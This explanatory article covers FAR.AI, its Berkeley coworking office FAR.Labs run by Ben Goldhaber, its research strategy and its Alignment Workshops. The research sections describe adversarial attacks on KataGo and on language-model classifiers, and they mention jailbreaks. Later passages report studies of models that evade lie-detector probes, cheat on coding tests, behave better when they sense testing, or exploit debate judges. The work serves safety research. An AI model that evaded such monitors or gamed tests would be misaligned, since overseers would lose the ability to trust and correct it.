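# Ben Goldhaber at FAR.AI and the organization's research strategy

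## Goldhaber's role and the running of FAR.Labs

Ben Goldhaber works in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. From mid-2023 to early 2025 he directed FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, California, for people and organizations working on that problem. The office belongs to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Goldhaber ran the office, while Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, and Karl Berzins, its chief operating officer at the time, ran the organization and its research.

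Most of Goldhaber's earlier jobs were in operations and engineering, according to his page on FAR.AI's site. His page at Coefficient Giving, his current employer, also lists work at Google and at financial startups. In 2019 and 2020 he published posts about forecasting on the forum LessWrong, several of them co-authored, on topics such as how to write good forecasting questions about AI. After FAR.Labs he helped start new organizations at the Future of Life Foundation. Since April 2026 he has worked on AI company governance at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Under both names it has been a main funder of FAR.AI, including the office Goldhaber used to run.

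Gleave and Berzins founded FAR.AI in July 2022. By December 2023, when it published the round-up *What's New at FAR.AI*, it had about twelve full-time staff and three lines of work: its own research, the shared office, and field building (bringing more people into a research field and connecting those already there). Both founders still lead it, Berzins now as president, according to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. The organization now describes itself in the same words as that title.

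### Why a research nonprofit runs an office

FAR.Labs probably opened partly because another Berkeley office serving much the same community closed that month, March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran that office through their nonprofit Lightcone, explained the decision in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Three organizations had their main office there, including FAR.AI and AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, and both of these moved to FAR.Labs.

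Goldhaber gave a broader reason in *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (September 2023), where he called the office an investment in "operations and coordination". Every small research group needs a lease, desks, food and someone to deal with the landlord, and researchers who handle all of that themselves will do less research. If several teams share an office, one staff can do this work for all of them. Sharing an office also helps with coordination because the teams meet each other. Goldhaber wanted members to work with one another, with other alignment organizations, and with academics and people from industry.

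FAR.AI added another argument that December. It wanted to help other people's research agendas along, but its own researchers and engineers had little time to spare. An office helps other groups and mostly uses up the time of operations staff. (FAR.AI had three of those, and they also supported the research team and produced the events.)

This takes attention away from other things. Pace thought he had to spend at least a fifth of each week, and ideally half, in the Lightcone office to know how it was doing. Lightcone's team also had a second site to look after. FAR.AI mostly avoids that particular problem because its own staff work at FAR.Labs.

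Habryka's deeper objection was that an office speeds up whatever its members are doing, so its value depends on whether they are doing good, which he had come to doubt by early 2023. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded parts of the surrounding community, had shaken his trust in that community. He also thought a lot of alignment research was suspiciously hard to distinguish from work that just makes AI more capable. If he was right, a well-run office could do more damage than a badly run one. Goldhaber's announcement is a one-page call for members and, unsurprisingly, doesn't address this objection, but the objection makes the choice of whom to admit much more important than it would be in an ordinary coworking space.

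### Whom to admit

When Goldhaber opened applications, FAR.Labs had about 30 members. Most came from four anchor organizations, and the rest were independent researchers and small teams. He planned to grow to 40 to 50 members by adding one to three organizations and perhaps a handful of individuals. Members had to be actively working on AI safety, either technical or governance, or on something close to it like field building, advocacy or fundraising. By December the office had about 40 members. Besides FAR.AI, the tenants included AI Impacts and MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

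Goldhaber gave organizations priority over individuals. He didn't explain why, but the likely reasons are that an organization brings several members at once, pays steadier dues, and has staff who already have a reason to come in every day. But colleagues who arrive together may keep talking mainly to each other. Pace saw something similar at Lightcone, where he thought few new projects had come out of the office except between people who already had a long history.

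Lightcone's experience also shows how admission criteria can go wrong. Pace wrote that in the last year he had mostly gone by whether people were in good standing in the surrounding community, such as having major funding or a wide readership, and that this let in many people whose work he didn't think highly of. Habryka regretted the opposite error of giving in to social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. The FAR.Labs requirement of active work in the field is easier to apply fairly than a judgment of standing, but it doesn't test whether the work is good, so it does little about Habryka's deeper worry.

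People can also use FAR.Labs without becoming members. FAR.AI now hosts visitors for up to four weeks at no charge, according to *Programs*, and in 2024 it invited selected Bay Area researchers and technologists to work from the office part-time. Both arrangements help with another of Pace's complaints, that an office is a long commitment that leaves little room to experiment. Four weeks is long enough for a visitor and the existing members to find out whether they have useful things to discuss.

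The field is small, and the admissions reflect that. One member organization is the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Goldhaber sits on its board.

### What to charge

In 2023 FAR.Labs ran at cost or at a slight loss. Goldhaber wanted members' dues to cover all of the office's daily running costs, and grants to cover programs, visitors and workshops.

The argument for free desks is that some of the people who would benefit most can't pay, such as independent researchers between grants. The argument against them comes from Lightcone's experience. Its offices cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time, or roughly $1.3 million a year before counting its own staff. Lightcone estimated that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. About two years later, its team wrote that charging for its next venue had made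 the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". It favored charging whenever possible, even though some worthwhile arrangements would then fall through. People who pay are customers and can complain, rather than depending on the goodwill of whoever runs the office. FAR.Labs charges members but not short-term visitors, which keeps most of that benefit while still giving people with no budget a place to work, if only for a month.

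Grants have nonetheless paid for a fair amount. Open Philanthropy recommended $280,000 for FAR.Labs at the start. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists no term for that grant but dates it to March 2023, the month the office opened, in its entry for the next one. The next grant was $1.7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) lists it among the related grants as "FAR Labs Office Space (2024)."

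That comes to about $570,000 a year, or around $14,000 for each of 40 members. That would be a lot to spend on seminars and visitors alone, and the grant's title mentions office space, so grants may well have paid some of the operating costs too. The published descriptions don't break the sum down. FAR.AI still sets its longer-term membership prices to cover operating costs.

### How much to put on

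Events at an office interrupt people's work. Goldhaber promised members fewer distractions but also wanted a culture in which they had interesting conversations, and these aims conflict somewhat. Pace had firmly favored events. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would prefer something like an ongoing festival of workshops and retreats for different audiences, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers attached.

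FAR.Labs remained primarily an office, with a moderate number of events. In 2023 it held lightning talks, lunch sessions, workshops, happy hours and a weekly seminar, which became its most visible program. In 2024 the seminar met on Wednesdays, and the speakers included Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and Sam Bowman, who lead safety work at frontier AI companies. *FAR Seminar* (2024) lists 21 recorded sessions between February 2024 and October 2025, on a good mix of topics. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, spoke on provably safe AI, Peter Barnett on how countries could verify an agreement, Kris Brown on category theory, and Andrew Freedman on what he had learned from running issue campaigns.

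According to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), the office also hosted over 1,000 visitor-days that year, some through residency and retreat programs. That averages about four visitors per working day.

Goldhaber also planned for the FAR.Labs team to offer programs in research and operational skills in 2024, both to members and to others in the field. He was particularly excited about training people to build and scale good teams, which was arguably the most distinctive part of the plan and the closest to his own background. It is unclear whether this training happened. FAR.AI's review of 2024 covers the seminars, visitors and part-time collaborators but doesn't mention management training. Some may have taken place during the residencies and retreats, but if so, FAR.AI didn't think it worth listing among the year's results.

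### FAR.Labs after Goldhaber

FAR.Labs continued after Goldhaber left in early 2025. That year FAR.AI advertised for a manager to handle daily operations at FAR.Labs. The advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, gives the number of people working there as over 40. The manager would work alongside a community manager and help with events of up to 75 people. FAR.AI had filled the post by the end of the year, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*, and was still releasing recordings of the weekly seminar. In 2026 FAR.Labs is open and accepts applications from prospective members and visitors. So membership grew by about a third in Goldhaber's first months and has since stayed near the bottom of his target of 40 to 50.

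Similar offices have opened in other cities. *Announcing Trajectory Labs, a Toronto AI safety office* describes one for about 30 people that has operated since January 2025, also with Open Philanthropy funding. That same month, the founders of a planned space in San Francisco praised FAR.Labs in *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), but argued that Berkeley was a worse location than San Francisco, where the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

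### Does the office speed up research?

Membership counts show that people want desks at FAR.Labs, but not that working there speeds up research. Testing that would require comparing members with similar people who worked elsewhere, with chance determining who joined. Otherwise, members might do better only because the office attracts people who would have done well anyway.

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 startups in a different building, one of the largest technology coworking hubs in the United States. Startups on the waiting list got whichever room became vacant, so who sat near whom was close to random. Being within 20 meters of another startup on the same floor made a startup 2.5 percentage points more likely to begin using web software that the other already used. Beyond 20 meters, startups on the same floor had no more influence than those on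 other floors, except that the effect extended to about 30 meters when the path between two rooms ran through a kitchen or another common area.

Socializing seems to explain most of the effect of proximity. Startups with nearby rooms were more likely to attend the same weekly lunch, and dissimilar startups that socialized learned the most from each other. This gives some support to FAR.Labs' practice of catering meals every day and seating governance people among technical ones. But adopting a neighbor's web software is very different from making progress on a research problem. Roche and her colleagues also compared near and far neighbors within a single building, so their result can't show that working in the building is better than working outside it.

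FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of either kind. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* calls the office a hub for AI safety innovation but gives no figure to support that. A good study would be hard to do at this size, though. Forty members make 780 possible pairs, many of them already colleagues, and Roche and her colleagues found only a small effect even with 10,840 pairs of startups.

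FAR.AI could gather evidence more easily, though, by counting the joint projects between members who had never worked together before they arrived. Pace thought the Lightcone office fell short in this respect. If FAR.AI had more good applicants than desks, it could also choose among them by lot and compare those admitted with those turned away a year later. The 2025 job advertisement included tracking how people use the space and how satisfied they are. That is useful for running an office, but members can be happy with the food and the desks without their research going any faster.

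Perhaps the best current evidence that members value FAR.Labs is that organizations that could rent elsewhere keep paying dues to be there, presumably because they think they get something for the money. This evidence is weaker when a member's budget comes from the same funder that supports the office.

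## Choosing research projects and testing them: the attacks on Go programs

FAR.AI's research team was small when Goldhaber ran the office. It had five technical staff in December 2023, so each project took up a good share of what FAR.AI could do. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, the organization looked for research agendas that were too large for an individual academic or independent researcher and didn't fit the interests of for-profit companies. It tried several at once and scaled up the most promising.

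About ten days earlier, *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) had given a slightly different reason why companies would leave such work alone: it was too early-stage for them. A company may pick up an early-stage idea once someone shows that it works, but if the idea runs against the company's interests, good results won't be enough and someone will have to apply pressure.

In 2023, the portfolio covered robustness, value alignment and methods for evaluating models. Robustness means how well a system performs in the worst case, including when an opponent is trying to make it fail. The value alignment work was mostly about better ways for AI systems to learn what people want from human feedback.

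### A portfolio or a single bet

FAR.AI contrasted itself with safety labs that pursue one research direction. The main argument for a portfolio of projects is that nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work. Most early ideas fail, and one or two people can often find out in a few months whether an idea deserves a team. A lab with several small projects can also drop one without closing down.

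A lab also has good reasons to bet on a single agenda. People who spend years on one problem build up tools and judgment that newcomers lack. Some agendas, especially theoretical ones, take years to produce anything that looks promising, and a lab that scales up early winners will tend to drop them. A funder can still spread bets across the field by supporting ten specialized groups. FAR.AI's five technical staff, split across three areas, came to fewer than two people per area, although it also worked with many outside collaborators.

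A lab can move a researcher to a better project within weeks, while a funder usually has to wait for a grant to run out. This speed is more useful when early results are a good guide to later ones, as they were in the robustness work.

### Why attack KataGo

Researchers have known since about 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Many expected such flaws to disappear once systems became capable enough. To test this, FAR.AI and its academic partners needed a system far better than any human at its task. They found one that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

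In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They picked it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. A program that trains by playing Go faces an opponent in every game, and in theory, an idealized form of training against itself leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo also looks ahead before each move, which gives it a chance to catch its own mistakes. If an attack worked on KataGo, many less capable systems would probably be vulnerable too.

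Goldhaber isn't an author of this paper or of its 2024 sequel, and the team posted the first version in November 2022, before he started at FAR.Labs.

### Training an opponent for one victim

KataGo learned Go by playing against copies of itself. Its neural network takes in a board position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search procedure then explores how the suggested moves might play out. The number of positions it examines before each move, called the number of visits, is a rough measure of how much computation it uses. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which improves later searches.

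Wang and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to train an adversarial policy, a player that learns to beat one AI system by exploiting its weaknesses. The main change was that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running KataGo on any position, but not seeing its weights.

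The adversary started as a random network and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They switched to stronger versions as it improved, then increased the number of visits KataGo used in its search.

These adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Training rewarded them only for beating KataGo, so they never had to learn what to do against someone who responds sensibly. Their losses to amateurs are good evidence that the method found a flaw in KataGo, because an adversary that had simply become the better Go player would have beaten the amateurs too.

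### The pass and the ring

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, scattered a few hopeless stones across KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. The computer rules gave KataGo no points for empty areas that also touched the adversary's stones, so the adversary won with the points from its corner.

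Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit because it works only under computer rules. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) replied in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in notion of how humans play, so its safety under human rules was largely luck. That's fair, but the skeptics were right that the flaw was shallow, since the adversary lost all 1,000 games after the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early.

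They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, where it is already much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

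More search helped KataGo, but the unpatched version still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. That figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

Humans can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary, which loses to beginners, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without any training against it.

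The project fits one half of FAR.AI's rule better than the other. It took eleven authors and over 2,200 days of GPU time, more than most individual academics can muster. But a team at DeepMind, a for-profit lab, independently built a similar attack on a copy of its own program AlphaZero, so at least one company was interested in the question.

### Three defenses

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 with adversarial training, in which a system trains on examples of attacks so that it learns to withstand them. He started a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether this defense and two others would hold against adversaries trained to beat them.

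For the second defense, the researchers trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third defense used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, so it might miss a ring that spans much of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals.

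| Defense | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (December 2023 version) | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions (May 2024 version) | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | New adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
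| Vision transformer | Original adversary after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses partly worked. Each version of KataGo in the nine-round contest usually beat all the adversaries it had already met, and defending against a known attack took little compute compared with finding a new one. The new adversary won 81% of games when its victim searched little, but only 4% when the victim searched more, at 4,096 visits. It needed less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the victim. The last adversary of the series kept winning at high search, but it needed 26% of its victim's compute.

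KataGo didn't learn the general idea. To a human, the new rings are minor variations on the old one, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them in a short lesson. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to the next variation.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because a different network failed in the same way. A program that plays only itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. This is plausible, but their transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment doesn't rule out a general weakness of neural networks. A direct test would keep KataGo's network and train it against a varied population of opponents, which is one of the approaches they suggest.

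### From Go to chatbots

Wu told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. That is the safest conclusion from this work, and it is enough to show that AI systems don't automatically become robust as they become more capable.

Gleave also argued in the same article that if the problem is unsolved in a domain as simple as Go, there is in the near term "little prospect of patching similar issues like jailbreaks in ChatGPT". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Go seems easier in some respects, because a player has only a few hundred legal moves and winning is the only goal, whereas a chatbot has to accept almost any text and stay useful while refusing some requests.

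But other differences make chatbots harder to attack. Language models learn from text by a huge number of people, which is far more varied than the games KataGo played against itself. A company can also put filters around its model, ban suspicious users and retrain after an attack, whereas the KataGo in these experiments stayed fixed while the adversary played millions of moves against it. That setup is realistic for a model anyone can download, but less so for one that runs only on a company's servers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

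When FAR.AI later tested chatbot safeguards in 2026, some companies' models held up and others broke with little effort. Gleave's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about the best-defended models. But KataGo also looked safe after its first round of adversarial training, until someone trained a new adversary that beat it.

### Attack and defense in language models

The obvious next step was to study language models directly, and FAR.AI began doing so before the second Go paper was out. Nikolaus Howe started the project in June 2023, and five more researchers joined over the next 14 months. This roughly matches the portfolio rule FAR.AI described. The final version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), covers models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

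Most of the experiments used classifiers, such as models that decide whether an email is spam. The strongest attack added ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of the input and adjusted them step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

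Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model over 50 times larger did worse than a small one. Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

More importantly, Howe and colleagues studied what happens when both sides keep using more compute. They fixed the attack's success rate at 2% and measured how much compute the attacker needed as the defender used more for adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points for each model size lie roughly on a line with a slope below 1. If the slope were one half, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. For every model size they studied,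 the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute.

However, the lines for larger models are higher, so the attacker needs more compute for any given amount of defense. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. That's encouraging, but it's a long extrapolation, based mainly on spam classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters and one kind of defense. Total compute also isn't quite the right comparison, since the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this study had to use more compute for each example.

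The results resembled those from Go. Models that had learned to resist nonsense at the end of a text also resisted it fairly well when it was placed near the end, especially if they were larger. But the defense didn't reliably carry over to nonsense at the beginning, whatever the model's size.

### Getting safety methods adopted

FAR.AI secured over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to 30 or more within a year, and also planned a technical governance team and more workshops. By 2028 it wants to make three to five major technical breakthroughs and have some influence on which safety standards the leading AI companies adopt.

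FAR.AI's strategy changed as the organization grew. It still does early research and encourages others to build on it, but it now also aims to turn the best ideas into prototypes at close to the scale of leading models and then get companies and governments to use them. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, Gleave wrote that his conversations with policymakers and developers had moved in 2025 from abstract, long-term risks to large-scale harm in the near term.

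This goal is harder to reach for some of the agendas chosen under the 2023 rule. A company may later adopt an idea that was simply too early for it, but it has less reason to adopt one that goes against its interests. FAR.AI now publishes rankings of how safe different models are, partly to give companies a reason to adopt such ideas.

Governments can supply another. In 2026 the European Commission's AI Office chose FAR.AI to lead a group assessing whether AI models could help people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work on risk scenarios, evaluations and adversarial testing. The results go directly to a regulator, so the path to adoption is very short.

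FAR.AI's work on deception is closer to the Go research. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model states something it believes is false. They used 163,016 labeled transcripts. On one set of tests in which AI agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe ranked a sabotaging step above an innocent one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap is small, but the probes need far less compute. They can also detect lies that can't be identified from the text. When two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal and only one was lying, a probe distinguished them almost perfectly. However, most of the training transcripts are artificial, and few include the model's reasoning.

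If developers use a fixed lie detector to train a model, the detector is in much the same position as the frozen KataGo, because the model may learn to beat it instead of becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that either can happen. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team argues that hiding from probes should be difficult, since a model needs its internal representations to do its work. But in a coding experiment described in FAR.AI's *The Deception Problem*, models that learned to cheat on tests also came to represent cheating as honest, which left no internal sign of lying for a detector to find. Combining heavy penalties for detected lies with limits on how far training could move the models from an honest starting point kept them honest.

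## Convening researchers: the Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's own team can work on only a few problems, so it also tries to get other people to take up AI safety, mainly through the Alignment Workshops, a series of one- or two-day meetings held by invitation. In *What's New at FAR.AI*, the organization reasoned that the field was so small compared with the problem that it needed more safety researchers, and that helping existing ones get more done wouldn't be enough.

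The workshops were at first mainly for established machine learning researchers, who could hear about current safety work and find collaborators. They are worth reaching because they already have the technical skills, and a professor who moves into safety may bring several students along. Later workshops have included more people from government and policy.

### Eight workshops

Researchers from AI companies and universities organized the first workshop, according to *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened it with a talk on the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. FAR.AI has hosted the series since the second workshop.

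| Workshop | Date | Participants | Nearby conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 27–28, 2023 | 80 | None |
| New Orleans | December 10–11, 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | July 21, 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Santa Cruz (Bay Area) | October 24–25, 2024 | 160 | None |
| Singapore | April 23, 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | December 1–2, 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | March 2–3, 2026 | Over 200 | None |
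| Seoul | July 6, 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML |

In January 2026 FAR.AI planned to increase its workshops from two a year to three and expand to new regions, including Asia and the Global South, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It then held workshops in London and Seoul. In late November, *Events* listed no third workshop for 2026, and the next one was in San Francisco in April 2027. However, the San Diego, London and Seoul workshops all took place within just over seven months.

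Goldhaber doesn't appear in FAR.AI's accounts of the workshops. Only the New Orleans, Vienna and Santa Cruz workshops took place while he was at FAR.Labs. The office's operations staff also produced the events, so he may well have helped with New Orleans. Gleave was on the program committees for Vienna and Santa Cruz, but Goldhaber wasn't on either.

### Where to hold them

Five of the eight workshops took place beside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. Thousands of researchers already travel to these, so attending a workshop next door adds only a day or two to their trip. This matters most for people who are only mildly curious about safety, since few of them would make a separate trip for it. FAR.AI can also use evening socials to reach people it didn't invite to the talks. Over 500 guests came to one in New Orleans, according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop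 2023* (2024). Tan (2024), in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, counted about 250 at a similar event, and nearly 100 people stayed for an informal "unconference" the next day.

Holding a workshop alongside a conference also ties it to the conference's date and city, and the conference draws far more machine learning researchers than policymakers. Participants still have most of a week of other talks to attend afterwards. The events in San Francisco, Santa Cruz and London show that a workshop can fill a room without a conference, at least where many safety researchers live nearby. But a workshop that relies on local safety researchers probably reaches fewer newcomers to the subject.

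Moving between continents has a similar trade-off. The speakers in Seoul included people from Alibaba, Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Korea's AI safety institute, who would have been harder to bring together in California. Myuhng-Joo Kim of the Korean institute described a six-month study with Singapore on whether AI agents leak data. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that both countries found an agent can complete a task flawlessly while leaking sensitive information. Kim concluded that countries can cooperate on testing without having the same laws, provided they share methods and trust each other. That is a decent argument for bringing their researchers together, but trust usually takes more than one meeting, and many participants will attend only once if the workshops keep moving.

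### Whom to invite

All the workshops are invite-only. The *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* asks applicants whether they currently do safety research, what stops them from doing more, and what they hope to gain from an event. It marks a Google Scholar profile as "highly preferred" and warns applicants not to expect a reply.

Busy people are more likely to come if they expect most conversations to be worthwhile. A newcomer who attended in London thought selection also helped junior people, because everyone had passed the same bar and so trusted each other a little from the start. The attendee's *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) estimates that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the applicants from one already very selective Cambridge fellowship.

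Choosing people by their publications favors those who least need introductions. If the aim is to bring new people into the field, a strong record in machine learning should count for more than a strong record in safety, but FAR.AI hasn't said how it weighs the two. It also hasn't said what share of participants were new to safety, which is probably the most useful number missing from its accounts of the workshops.

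The speakers, at least, often return. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, spoke at all six workshops from Vienna to Seoul. Returning speakers give a traveling series some continuity, but they aren't new recruits.

### What stays private

The workshops are off the record by default. The rules in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* cover every interaction at the venue and every message on the event's platforms. A journalist may report a conversation only if the participant explicitly agrees, and speakers in the main room may choose to go on the record.

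This lets someone from an AI company describe a failed safety test, or disagree with their employer, without seeing it reported the next day. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) mentions an evening conversation about what went wrong with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed less than a month earlier. People who had worked for or against the bill would probably have said less with a reporter present. The drawback is that outsiders can't check what companies tell each other about safety, and researchers who weren't invited learn less.

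FAR.AI reduces this drawback by publishing many of the talks. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists 32 recordings, but it leaves out three sessions that outsiders would arguably most want to see. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes them: a conversation with the former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan, a panel of the leading funders of alignment research, and a closing session with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

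### Two days in London

The New Orleans workshop had 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 40 presentations in a single day, 20 of them five minutes long. A five-minute talk can help attendees decide whom to speak with afterward, but it is too short for them to examine an experiment.

The London workshop had 34 talks over two days (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). They covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation, governance and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check). Two speakers from the European Union's AI Office explained how its code of practice applies to AI companies.

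Gleave opened by arguing that the main obstacle to coordination on safety is the lack of a shared standard rather than a lack of solutions. Until people agree on what makes a system safe, companies and governments have no basis for holding each other to account. He wanted AI developers to work more like civil and nuclear engineers, who build systems from separate parts, use rules of thumb that experiments have confirmed, and then test the whole system.

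The number of tests needed helps explain why he cares about the parts. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about 4.6 million independent test tasks without a failure. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past all three, and the developer can test each safeguard with far fewer trials. But if the same attacks get past all three, one in 100 still gets through. Gleave told the Seoul workshop that when FAR.AI's testers examine leading companies' models, they often find that every safeguard fails except one. So the safeguards often lack the independence this approach needs, and one new attack could break the whole system.

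He also said in London that the field already has usable tools, such as probes that detect deception, but mostly fails to use them. Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind then showed in a lightning talk that training a model against such probes can backfire, as Cundy and Gleave had found. The two talks are compatible if developers use the probes to check models and not to train them. But a company that has to pass a probe test to release its model will be tempted to train against the probe, so a good standard would need rules about training as well as a passing score.

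Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a way to deal with models that behave better when they think they are being tested. He used the theory of imperfect recall, which studies players who can't tell which of several situations they are in. If a test looks exactly like real use, a model can't behave well only during the test. The approach is sound in principle but difficult in practice, because developers would have to make tests more realistic faster than models get better at spotting them. At the San Diego workshop, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had reported rates of test awareness of 1–2% in an older Claude model and 20.6% in experimental ones.

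Two speakers reported contrasting results on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that it can make models less likely to game their training. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that it can backfire when the debaters exploit the judge's biases. Differences in the judges or the tasks may explain this. Researchers with contrasting results can probably work out the reason faster by talking than by reading each other's papers, which is a good part of the case for workshops.

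The newcomer also got more from the conversations than from the talks. They had three or four meetings a day arranged through an app, and many more over coffee and meals. They were studying whether methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge remove it or only hide it, and they asked many people why researchers usually look for the answer in a model's activity on particular inputs rather than in its fixed weights. Several responded by asking what exactly the newcomer was trying to measure, which the newcomer found more useful than a direct answer. Two people independently sent them to the same researcher, who reviewed the project as if it were a paper. Someone else suggested a collaboration.

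This is one account, written the same month by someone who enjoyed the event. It is good evidence that a workshop can improve a newcomer's project. But the writer had already joined a safety fellowship, so the account doesn't show that workshops bring established machine learning researchers into the field.

### Is it worth the money?

Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, according to Good Ventures. That is about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants. The grant was "to support" the workshop, so it may not have covered all the expenses. Participants also spent two days each at the workshop, about 300 days of work in total, which is more than one person does in a year.

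In April 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.8 million over two years for FAR Futures, FAR.AI's program of events and outreach. The grant also supported activities besides the workshops, so dividing it by the number of workshop participants would overstate the cost per participant.

The New Orleans grant is about the size of one good salary. In 2025, FAR.AI offered $115,000 to $180,000 for a *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager* to plan its events. If the workshop led one or two strong researchers to spend an extra year on useful safety work, the grant was probably worth it. With 149 attendees, it seems quite likely that it did, but nobody outside FAR.AI can check.

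FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published any data on whether the workshops led to new collaborations or changes of research direction. In its account of the New Orleans workshop, it credits the event with having brought alignment "into the mainstream", but the only evidence it offers is who came and how much they liked it. The five testimonials on its events page aren't from a random sample of attendees, since all five are from people who helped plan a workshop, spoke at one, or work for one of FAR.AI's funders.

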